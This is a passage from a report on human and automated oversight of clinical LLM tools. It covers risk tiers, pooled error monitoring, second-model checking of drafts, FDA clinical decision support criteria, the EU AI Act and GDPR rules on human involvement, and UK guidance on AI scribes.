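| Low | Patient education, scheduling, billing queries | Local procedures, approved prompts, human sign-off before anything leaves the organisation |
| Moderate | Record summaries, draft notes and referrals, drug information | Clinician review of every output, training, audit logs, periodic quality checks |
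| High | Treatment recommendations, discharge summaries, replies to patients about care plans | Formal validation, defined limits on use, approval by several disciplines, continuous monitoring |
| Critical | Autonomous diagnosis or prescribing, which would include renewing prescriptions without prior review | No routine use without extensive regulatory approval, safety trials and real-time human override |

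With the tiers, committees and technical staff would not have to validate a scheduling assistant as thoroughly as a tool that recommends treatment. Clinicians would save much less work, because they would still have to review every output in the moderate tier. To reduce reading time, a hospital would have to go further, for example by checking only a sample of low-risk documents.

The framework is based on medical device regulation, where matching safeguards to potential harm is well established. Its tiers rest on judgements about harm rather than formal estimates of probability, and they are not evidence that clinicians using them would catch more errors. The tiers also classify types of use, although the danger can vary greatly from one draft to the next. Record summaries are in the moderate tier and discharge summaries in the high tier, but either can leave out an allergy. In Biro's simulated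 inbox, the draft that missed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis would have looked routine to anyone who didn't recognise the signs.

### Monitoring what several tools have in common

In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring LLMs by capability instead of by task. Hospitals traditionally monitor each predictive model separately, because a model trained to predict sepsis in one group of patients, for instance, will become less accurate as the patients change. An LLM isn't trained for one task in one population, and a hospital may use the same one for visit notes, discharge summaries and instructions to patients. All three depend on its ability to summarise, so a weakness in summarising could affect them all.

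Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital where staff occasionally report missing information in documents from each of three AI tools. The reports on any one tool don't seem to indicate a problem, but together they show that the tools omit information when the input exceeds a certain length. The hospital can then shorten the input for all three.

Pooling reports from several tools can reveal a problem that separate counts miss. Suppose each of three tools normally produces 10 reported omissions a month, and one month each produces 15. If reports arrive independently, a given tool would reach 15 or more by chance about one month in twelve, so nobody would be alarmed. But the combined total, normally 30, would reach 45 or more by chance less than one month in a hundred. Pooling can also hide a fault in a single tool. If only one tool rises to 15, the total is 35, and a total at least that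 high would occur by chance about one month in five. Hospitals would therefore need to check both the separate and the combined counts.

This kind of monitoring would avoid duplicated audits and could remove a cause of error before it affects hundreds more drafts. It wouldn't shorten the clinician's review of the current draft, and Kellogg and colleagues expect very high-risk uses to keep both human oversight and their own monitoring. They argue for it using hypothetical examples rather than a trial. The monitoring also needs a reliable supply of error reports, and clinicians are least likely to report omissions they don't notice.

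### Checking drafts with a second model

Kellogg and colleagues suggest that "judge" LLMs could screen large numbers of outputs cheaply, with people reviewing only the flagged ones. Their proposal is for monitoring, but a hospital could also run the check before the clinician reads the draft. A second model can compare every sentence of a note with the transcript, which clinicians rarely have time to do. In a system like g-AMIE, it could also check for unasked questions before the patient leaves the chat.

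Whether this improves on ordinary review depends on how well the second model chooses. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 drafts contain an error and that clinicians reading all of them at normal speed catch a third, or about 23. Now suppose that a second model flags 200 drafts, and clinicians read only those, three times as slowly, and catch two thirds of the errors in them. They spend 40% less time reading. If the flagged drafts contain 60% of the errors, the clinicians catch 28, but if they contain 30%, the clinicians catch only 14. Selective review catches more errors only if

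share of errors in flagged drafts > catch rate at normal speed ÷ catch rate with careful reading

which in this example means more than half.

g-AMIE's guardrail agent is a working example of a second check, though it looks for advice rather than errors. The low rate of advice in the trial is encouraging, but the dialogue agent also had instructions to withhold advice, so the result doesn't show how much the guardrail added. The count of scribe errors by Fox and colleagues is a warning about thresholds, because a lenient instruction led the checking model to find errors in nearly every note. A hospital that used such an instruction would save no reading time, while a strict one could let real errors through.

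Two models may also make the same mistakes. Kellogg and colleagues point out that many LLMs share training data and methods, and recommend that hospitals test related models when they find a weakness in one. If the drafting model expands an abbreviation wrongly, a similar model may well fail to flag the error. The clinician may then read that passage less carefully because the software has already checked it.

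Hospitals can estimate how many errors the second model misses by having clinicians carefully review a random sample of the drafts it did not flag, mixed with flagged ones and with the labels hidden. Kellogg and colleagues stress that judge models themselves need validation and continuing oversight.

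## The US device rule on independent review

In the United States, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if the clinicians are able to review the reasons for its advice. Developers of medical devices may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. Congress narrowed the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 520(o)(1)(E) excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition.

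The FDA does not check the accuracy of the excluded software before it goes on sale, so patients depend on the developer's testing, the hospital's checks and the clinician who reads the advice.

### The four criteria

The exclusion applies only to software that meets all four criteria.

| Criterion | What the software must do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | Avoid acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment | It reads an X-ray |
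| 2. Medical information | Display, analyse or print information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines | It relies on sources that nobody can verify |
| 3. Recommendations | Support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | It gives its recommendations to patients |
| 4. Independent review | Enable the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on it | It does not disclose which facts it used |

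Each criterion concerns the developer's intended purpose for the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways.

The first two criteria determine which data software may use and still be excluded from the device definition. An LLM may read a radiologist's report but not the scan itself. FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information and continuous glucose monitor readings as a pattern, though it acknowledges a continuum between them.

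For the third criterion, health professionals include nurses, pharmacists and physician assistants as well as doctors. The software may inform their judgement but not replace or direct it. Software that gives recommendations to patients is a device, although FDA has separate policies of not enforcing its device requirements for some low-risk products. The version of AMIE that told patients in Boston their possible diagnoses would probably fail this criterion if Google sold it for that purpose. FDA gives no example of a draft reply that a clinician checks before the patient sees it.

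FDA is clearer about discharge documents. It lists software that helps a clinician assemble them among its examples of excluded functions, provided the software also meets the fourth criterion. Ambient scribes may not need to meet the four criteria at all. Covington, a US law firm, notes that FDA has previously treated some documentation software as administrative support, which Congress excluded separately. But a scribe that adds a diagnosis the clinician never mentioned is arguably making a recommendation, so the four criteria would apply to that function.

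Congress also let the health secretary bring excluded software back under regulation if the secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must give notice and allow a period for comment before issuing a final order.

### What the clinician should be able to see

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers give clinicians four kinds of information:

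- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the method, the data and the results of validation studies
- the facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, and any gaps, such as a missing test result

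The first three can appear in the labelling, while the last should be part of the output. FDA expects an adequate explanation even when the algorithm is proprietary. It also advises developers to put the most important information first, because too much detail can make review harder.

Two of the FDA's examples fail only the fourth criterion. One tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Its developer doesn't adequately disclose which facts the software takes from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The other tool ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It shows which patient information it used, but doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

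LLMs make this kind of explanation difficult. FDA wants clinicians to understand how the software's logic applied to their patient, but an LLM's stated reasons are also generated text and may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. A tool that quotes a guideline, with its date, beside each suggestion at least gives the clinician something to check. Covington notes that the guidance does not address how AI products, including chatbots for clinicians and tools that write referral letters, can meet the criteria. FDA mentions AI techniques among the methods a developer might describe.

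### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA published drafts of the guidance in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. It replaced that version on 6 January 2026, then reissued the new text on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but Covington sees no fundamental change of approach.

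| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail criterion 3 | Fail criterion 4 |
| Information about a patient | What clinicians commonly discuss | Also other information, if accepted sources support its relevance |
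| Explanations for clinicians | Detailed recommendations on what to disclose | Similar recommendations, with more emphasis on usability |

FDA calls its new policy on single recommendations enforcement discretion, meaning that the software is still legally a device but FDA chooses not to apply the device rules to it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's commentary, blurs this distinction by describing such software as potentially "non-device". A developer who relies on the policy depends on FDA keeping it. The statutory exclusion is more secure, because removing it would take a change in the law or a final order from the health secretary.

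The 2022 approach encouraged developers to list several options even when only one made sense, which may have made review worse. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists were much more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when it came first in a list of five than when it appeared alone. One experiment with 20 cases is too little evidence to settle how software should present advice, but it is a reason to doubt that a list protects the clinician's independence.

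Covington points out that FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". A developer who programs fixed rules for a narrow condition can work out in advance when only one option is suitable, but an LLM generates an answer for each patient and may give a single diagnosis because it failed to generate the alternatives. FDA allows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but the clinician may need to redo the reasoning to check this.

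FDA also moved time-critical use from the third criterion to the fourth, after critics objected that the statute's wording on recommendations contains no time limit. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, confirms that urgency still counts against a product. FDA's concern is automation bias, because a clinician who must act at once has too little time to consider other information and is more likely to rely on the software. FDA uses the term for both following bad advice and failing to act because the software gave no warning.

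The guidance does not define "time-critical" in general terms, but its examples suggest where the boundary lies. FDA does not intend to regulate software that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from factors such as smoking and blood pressure, but it does intend to regulate the same software if the prediction is for an event within 24 hours. A tool that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain can benefit from enforcement discretion, but one for acute back pain after an injury cannot.

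### Two LLM tools under the criteria

The first of two invented tools suggests medication for adults with high blood pressure at routine appointments. It reads the diagnosis, clinic blood pressure readings, kidney tests and current medication from the EHR, searches a published guideline, and ranks suitable drugs with a supporting passage for each.

The second tool monitors patients in an emergency department for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Whenever staff update the record, an LLM analyzes their notes, the laboratory results and the latest vital signs. If it detects possible sepsis, the tool sounds an alarm and displays an instruction to start antibiotics.

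| Criterion | Blood pressure adviser | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | Meets it, because separate clinic readings are not a pattern | May meet it with isolated measurements, but not with hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings |
| 2. Medical information | Meets it, using the record and a published guideline | Probably meets it for notes and laboratory results |
| 3. Recommendations | Meets it, by giving the clinician a ranked list | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnosis and directs treatment |
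| 4. Independent review | Probably meets it, if it shows the facts it used, any missing results, the guideline and how well the software performed in tests | Fails, because staff need to act quickly |
| Likely status | Outside device regulation | Regulated as a device |

FDA's examples closely resemble both. FDA excludes from device regulation a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure using practice guidelines, but it regulates software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke. A better explanation would not take the sepsis alarm outside device regulation. The policy on single recommendations would not do so either, because the alarm also fails the fourth criterion.

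The blood pressure adviser could lose its exclusion after a small change. If it analysed a stream of readings from a wearable monitor, it would fail the first criterion. If the LLM added drugs from its training without a verifiable source, the developer would struggle to satisfy the second and fourth criteria. If it recommended only one drug, it would fail the third criterion and depend on enforcement discretion.

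An excluded tool can still give unsafe advice. Suppose a patient's pregnancy is recorded only in a nurse's note that the blood pressure adviser doesn't read. The tool might recommend an ACE inhibitor, a common blood pressure drug that can harm a fetus, and support it with an accurate quotation from the guideline. Even if the tool stated which parts of the record it had used, the clinician would still have to remember the pregnancy or look for it.

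### Whether review happens

A developer can satisfy the fourth criterion without showing that clinicians catch errors. FDA recommends disclosing the results of validation studies but sets no minimum accuracy. It suggests that developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but does not ask them to report how often clinicians catch errors. The software's legal status does not depend on whether clinicians review its recommendations in practice.

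FDA's depression example shows how disclosure alone can change whether software is regulated as a device. The developer could correct the stated faults by supplying the full study reports, identifying the most relevant studies and adding the warnings from the drug labels. The software could then fall outside device regulation while recommending the same treatments. Those additions would help clinicians who read them carefully, but much of the material could be in documents that busy clinicians never open.

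Seeing the reasons for a recommendation doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. The fourth criterion is supposed to help clinicians judge for themselves, but in the Spitzer experiment, step-by-step reasoning helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct advice.

Regulating the software's design instead of the quality of review has practical advantages. FDA can examine what a product displays before it reaches the market, whereas the quality of review varies with each hospital's staffing and workload. If developers had to test clinicians' responses to every drug-interaction warning, simple and useful tools would cost more and arrive later. Clinicians also can't review a recommendation properly without seeing its basis, so disclosure is necessary, though not sufficient.

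A developer could run a better test without a large trial by giving clinicians realistic recommendations, some with planted errors, allowing them the same amount of time they would have at work, and reporting how many errors they caught. This would fit easily within the usability testing that FDA already suggests. Few developers have much reason to run such a test voluntarily, since a poor result could suggest that their product should be regulated as a device.

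Critics also object to FDA's evidence on automation bias. Cooley notes that the agency cites only a 2004 aeronautics paper, from before smartphones were widespread, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. The criticism of the citation is fair, but newer evidence supports FDA's concern. In the Lahore trial, for example, flawed LLM advice lowered the scores of AI-trained physicians who had about 12 minutes per case.

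That evidence also suggests that the FDA's rule is too narrow. Time pressure probably makes automation bias worse, but clinicians can follow bad advice even when they have time to question it. Under the guidance, a developer of non-urgent software can address automation bias by supplying information, whether or not that information changes how clinicians respond.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

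On 18 August 2026, FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, including LLMs. FDA's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as a request for early input. The paper is not draft guidance, and FDA does not address whether it has the legal authority to adopt the paper's ideas.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, with four levels: giving information without directing action, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences of relying on an incorrect output would be, from limited to severe.

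Software with the same level of independence can carry very different risks. According to MedTech Dive, FDA compares software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for strep throat with software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A wrong decision could cause harm in either case, but clot-dissolving drugs can cause fatal bleeding. A score for future cardiovascular risk has the lowest level of independence because it doesn't direct anyone to act.

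Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives more detail, though Innolitics sells regulatory services to device developers and welcomes much of the proposal. In FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. Software for patients might rank higher on the second axis because patients are less able to check the output. FDA would also count unnecessary referrals to emergency care as a harm, so a chatbot could not earn a good safety rating by sending every user to emergency care.

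The first axis treats a clinician's supervision as a protection, much as the fourth criterion does. How much protection it gives depends on the share of errors the clinician catches. In the paediatric discharge trial, for example, most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations remained after review. A regulator that assumed supervised software was much safer than autonomous software would overestimate the difference for such errors.

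FDA also proposes assessing these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Developers would first run the software through standard tests of its knowledge and safety, then confirm its performance under more realistic conditions. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that FDA would evaluate the finished product as people would use it, rather than the underlying model alone.

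The proposal could produce evidence about clinician review, but only with a suitable study design. Innolitics lists automation bias among the subjects that FDA suggests for the standard tests. For the second stage, it describes five options:

- running the software on past patients' data
- running it during care with its output hidden from clinicians
- testing it with actors as patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
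- conducting a prospective study, which follows its use from the start

The first two can measure the software's errors but not whether clinicians catch them. A prospective study could measure both, if the researchers identified errors independently and then checked what the clinicians did. According to Innolitics, FDA would not require a prospective study for every device.

FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers might repeat the standard tests, look for declining performance and have clinicians review samples of real outputs. This could reveal problems that a short study misses, particularly after a model changes, but patients would encounter some of those problems before they were detected. Lenz observes that FDA has suggested a similar trade-off for other devices but has been reluctant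 to adopt it.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA doesn't explain which generative AI functions count as devices, or how positions on the two axes correspond to its existing classes of low, moderate and high risk. The proposals concern devices, so even if they led to much stronger testing, they might not apply to the blood pressure adviser.

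### Responses and FDA's next step

The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. This position is compatible with the two axes, but it leaves open how much a clinician's review should count towards safety.

In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups have asked FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This argument applies just as well to excluded software, whose developers may have test results and error reports that no individual clinician could collect. But the exclusion leaves clinicians to judge that software from whatever information its developer provides.

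The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and healthcare systems, supports the two axes but wants clearer criteria for using them. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that developers and FDA reviewers could otherwise place similar products differently. Google's g-AMIE, for instance, is hard to place because it drafts a message for a physician's approval, which FDA could reasonably classify as either directing the physician to act or acting under supervision.

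The Chamber also wants FDA to decide whether software is a device under section 520(o) before assessing its risk. It opposes sharp boundaries between risk categories, because developers might design products to stay just below a boundary instead of making them safer. The four criteria already create this incentive, since a small change in a product's input or output can determine whether FDA regulates it.

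When FDA assesses how serious an error could be, the Chamber wants it to consider whether a human reviews the output before it affects the patient, and how qualified that person is. This is reasonable, because a layperson is less likely than a specialist to spot a bad recommendation. But it also matters how much time reviewers have, whether they have access to the source, and what share of errors they actually catch. FDA could require developers to measure that share before it counts human review in a product's favor.

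The Chamber also objects to describing software as "competent", because the word could imply a general ability that the software doesn't have. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some experts question FDA's legal authority over devices capable of performing a doctor's duties.

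The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 submissions offering widely varied advice. In September, a health department spokesperson had told MedTech Dive that FDA would use the discussion paper to inform future guidance. In November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) still described the policy as something the agency planned to develop.

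Covington expects that formal guidance could take months or years. FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came years later. In the meantime, developers may learn from individual decisions what the agency will accept. For example, Innolitics reports that in December 2025 FDA cleared an UpDoc product that uses an LLM for conversation, layered over a fixed protocol and supervised by a clinician.

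## Human oversight in European and British rules

In the United States, advisory software can stay outside device regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its advice. The European Union has no such exemption. Its AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) treats most medical software that informs clinical decisions as high-risk. The developer of such a system must make human oversight possible, and the hospital using it must assign people to oversee it. The Act does not apply in Great Britain, where guidance for the National Health Service (NHS) makes clinicians responsible for checking what AI scribes write.

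### When a clinical LLM tool is high-risk

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and if that product needs an independent assessment before sale. One of those laws is the 2017 Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment.

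Rule 11 of the MDR then assigns the software to a class. Manufacturers can generally certify class I software themselves. Software in higher classes needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products, and this requirement makes AI software in those classes high-risk.

| What the software does | MDR class | High-risk under Article 6(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Yes |
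| The same, if the decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery | IIb | Yes |
| The same, if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III | Yes |
| Monitors physiological processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | Yes |
| Serves any other medical purpose | I | No |

The hypothetical blood pressure adviser would probably not be regulated as a device in the United States, but in the EU it would be at least class IIa under Rule 11 because clinicians would use its information to choose a drug. The rule applies even when a clinician can check the advice.

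Documentation tools are harder to classify. A scribe that only records what was said arguably has no medical purpose, so it would not be a medical device or high-risk. But doctors also use notes to decide on treatment, and a draft reply that tells a patient to stop a drug comes close to giving medical advice. Emergency triage systems can be high-risk on a separate basis, because Annex III of the Act lists them.

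### The powers in Article 14

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it. The design must give the overseer five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| The overseer must be able to | Part of the review | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capabilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Deciding how closely to check | Knowing that a chart summary draws on only a few of the notes |
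| Stay aware of automation bias | Accepting | Reading a fluent draft closely after many good ones |
| Interpret the output correctly | Accepting or refining | Opening the passage of the record behind a sentence |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Refining or dismissing | Replacing a wrong diagnosis, or correcting a note after signing it |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | None for a single draft | Preventing software from ordering more tests |

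Refining a draft means overriding part of the output, and dismissing it means disregarding all of it. None of the five abilities in Article 14 corresponds to accepting a draft, because the article doesn't require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. Software that acts on its own until somebody stops it could in principle comply, if that level of oversight suited the risk. For some biometric identification, the Act requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for medical advice.

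Being able to override an output also does little to help clinicians notice what is missing from it, so the provider's account of what the software tends to omit may be more useful than an edit button.

Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of the five protections. The physicians in the Lahore trial had trained in evaluating LLM output critically, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. A provider could describe the bias accurately in the instructions without changing how clinicians read drafts.

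### The hospital's duty in Article 26

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

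These duties cover most of van de Sande and colleagues' conditions for meaningful oversight, but Article 26 doesn't mention time. A hospital could argue that it complies even if trained doctors with full authority to reject drafts have only ten seconds to review each one. A regulator could reply that "support" must include enough time to read the draft, but the Act sets no minimum.

### The postponement to August 2028

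Neither article yet applies to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in late July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Systems that are high-risk because of product law must now comply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists medical devices among them. For the uses listed in Annex III, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Lawmakers postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

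Some products will have even longer to comply. A developer that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling that system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Developers of LLM tools often replace the underlying model, and a new model would arguably count as a significant change. If regulators disagreed, a tool launched in July 2028 could remain exempt from Article 14 for years. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, however, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, and some public hospitals may count as public authorities.

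The Omnibus could also reduce what Article 14 requires of medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product laws such as the MDR already give equal or better protection. It can then limit the matching duties in the AI Act, including those in Article 14 but not those in Article 26. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce errors in use but has no article on human oversight, so it would be hard to justify removing Article 14 altogether. For machinery, lawmakers went further and moved most of the AI requirements into the machinery law.

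The AI literacy duty already applies and covers all AI systems, including scribes that are not medical devices. The Omnibus weakened this duty. Hospitals must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is already in force and has a separate rule on human involvement. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on health data, the organisation needs safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that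 serves a substantial public interest.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what counts as such a decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman known as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told OQ her score but would not disclose how it had weighted the facts behind it. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it lacked the information.

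The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's position. As the law firm Michalsons reports the order, producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that this conclusion depended on a factual finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to cover banks whose staff are involved in the decision but nearly always follow the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so people are protected even if they never invoke it.

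### Signing without reading

The ruling concerned loans, and applying it to medicine is an inference, but it suggests that a signature alone doesn't make a decision human. If an LLM sorts referrals to a heart clinic and recommends rejecting some, and the clinicians sign every recommendation unread, the software has in effect made the decisions. A rejection could affect a patient at least as much as a refused loan. EU data protection authorities already hold that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

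The clinic would bear most of the legal consequences because it controls the data. It would need the patient's explicit consent or a suitable law, and would have to give patients meaningful information about the software's logic. Few hospitals that describe their tools as "clinician reviewed" will have prepared for these requirements.

Signing an AI-drafted visit note unread is unlikely to turn it into an automated decision, because the note usually records decisions the clinician has already made with the patient. But the GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to be able to show that they do. A hospital whose clinicians routinely sign notes unread would have trouble showing this.

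The acceptance rate can't show whether clinicians read an LLM's advice. If the advice is right 95% of the time, a careful clinician who corrects every mistake will accept 95% of it, and one who never reads it will accept 100%. A court that looked only at how often clinicians followed the advice might conclude that both were rubber-stamping it. To show that its clinicians make the decisions, a hospital would need to know what they did with the 5% of advice that was wrong.

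Britain has its own version of the GDPR, and the CJEU's ruling does not bind British courts. Parliament rewrote the British rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, privacy guidance from March 2026, concludes that the right does not apply to AI scribes because they make no decisions about care. That reasoning would not cover a tool that recommends a diagnosis.

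### When a scribe is a medical device in Britain

British guidance on this question has changed since 2025. NHS England published its first guidance on ambient scribes in April of that year. *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, a law firm commentary by Sinclair McAusland, explained that a scribe would be a medical device if it produced summaries for a medical purpose.

The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), drew a narrower distinction on 29 July 2026. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples, and NHS England updated its own guidance the same day to refer to them.

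| Not a medical device | Medical device |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation | Adds "generated insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments |
| Summarises a consultation | Only summarises, but the manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis" |
| Arranges information into medication or problem lists | Saves transcripts without review, then decides on tests and orders them |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | Suggests diagnoses from dictation and test results |
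| Drafts a letter or discharge summary from the conversation and the record | |

A clinician reviews the output in every example in the left-hand column. But software that suggests diagnoses is still regulated, even if a clinician is meant to review its suggestions. In the last example on the right, the software shows little or none of its reasoning, so the clinician has to rely on it. The FDA's fourth criterion addresses a similar problem.

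A manufacturer can't avoid regulation with a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" if its website or sales material implies otherwise. Advertising alone can make a product a medical device, so a scribe that is said to be one that "guides diagnosis" is regulated even if it does exactly the same thing as an unregulated scribe. If a scribe hallucinates a diagnosis, that doesn't make it a device, because the MHRA doesn't regard the mistake as giving the product a new purpose. The MHRA does expect manufacturers to design against such mistakes.

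Even when a scribe is a medical device, Great Britain may regulate it less strictly than the EU does. Under the 2002 regulations that still apply in Great Britain, software is in class IIa if it allows direct diagnosis, which includes giving decisive information for a diagnosis. Most other software is in class I and needs no outside certification. A tool that only suggested treatment for a known condition might therefore be in class I in Great Britain, but in class IIa or higher in the EU and in Northern Ireland, where the EU's device rules apply.

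Doctors and patient advocates objected to the July guidance. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports their concern that the guidance relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) argues that too much responsibility falls on individual clinicians and NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals), and that regulators could treat similar products differently because they are marketed differently. A month after the guidance appeared, The Next Web reported that 27 scribes were in use, none of them regulated as a medical device.

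The complaint about marketing is only partly fair, because the MHRA also considers what a product does. The "insights" feature makes a scribe a device whatever the manufacturer calls it. The complaint about responsibility is stronger. Fox and colleagues found that unsigned scribe notes often contain errors, and a manufacturer whose scribe isn't regulated as a device doesn't have to give the MHRA evidence that clinicians catch them. Suppliers to the NHS must still meet a clinical safety standard, but they certify themselves for the national registry of scribes, and NHS England checks only that they have completed the requirements.

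The British rules could change again. In September, a national commission published its proposals for regulating healthcare AI (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). The government has accepted all 44 recommendations, according to *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026).

### What NHS clinicians must check

The privacy guidance of March 2026 gives clinicians the most specific instructions. Clinicians must check the scribe's output every time they use it, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and correct any inaccuracy before the text enters the record. If the scribe has translated the consultation, someone who understands the language may need to check the translation. Clinicians should also remove details about other people that don't belong in the record. NHS England recommends ending each letter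 with a line stating that a scribe helped to write it and that the health or care professional, identified by role, has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it.

The guidance doesn't specify how soon clinicians should review the note. A meaningful review probably has to happen the same day, before the clinician's memory of the visit fades. The guidance also doesn't tell clinicians to compare the note with the transcript.

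Once a clinician has signed the summary as accurate, the hospital may delete the recording and the transcript. If the clinician signs without reading the summary, the hospital may therefore delete the only evidence that it is wrong. An exception lets the hospital keep recordings it needs to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The hospital could use this exception to keep a random sample and audit which errors its clinicians catch.

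Managers have duties too. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA, NHS England asks boards to make sure that staff receive training, the organisation considers automation bias, and someone monitors risks and results. It also advises trusts to collect their own performance data rather than depend on the manufacturer's.

### Who answers for errors

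A clinician who uses an AI scribe is responsible and accountable for the accuracy of what goes into the record. This responsibility is professional, and doesn't mean the clinician will personally pay if a patient is harmed. NHS England calls liability for AI "complex and largely uncharted", with little case law to settle it.

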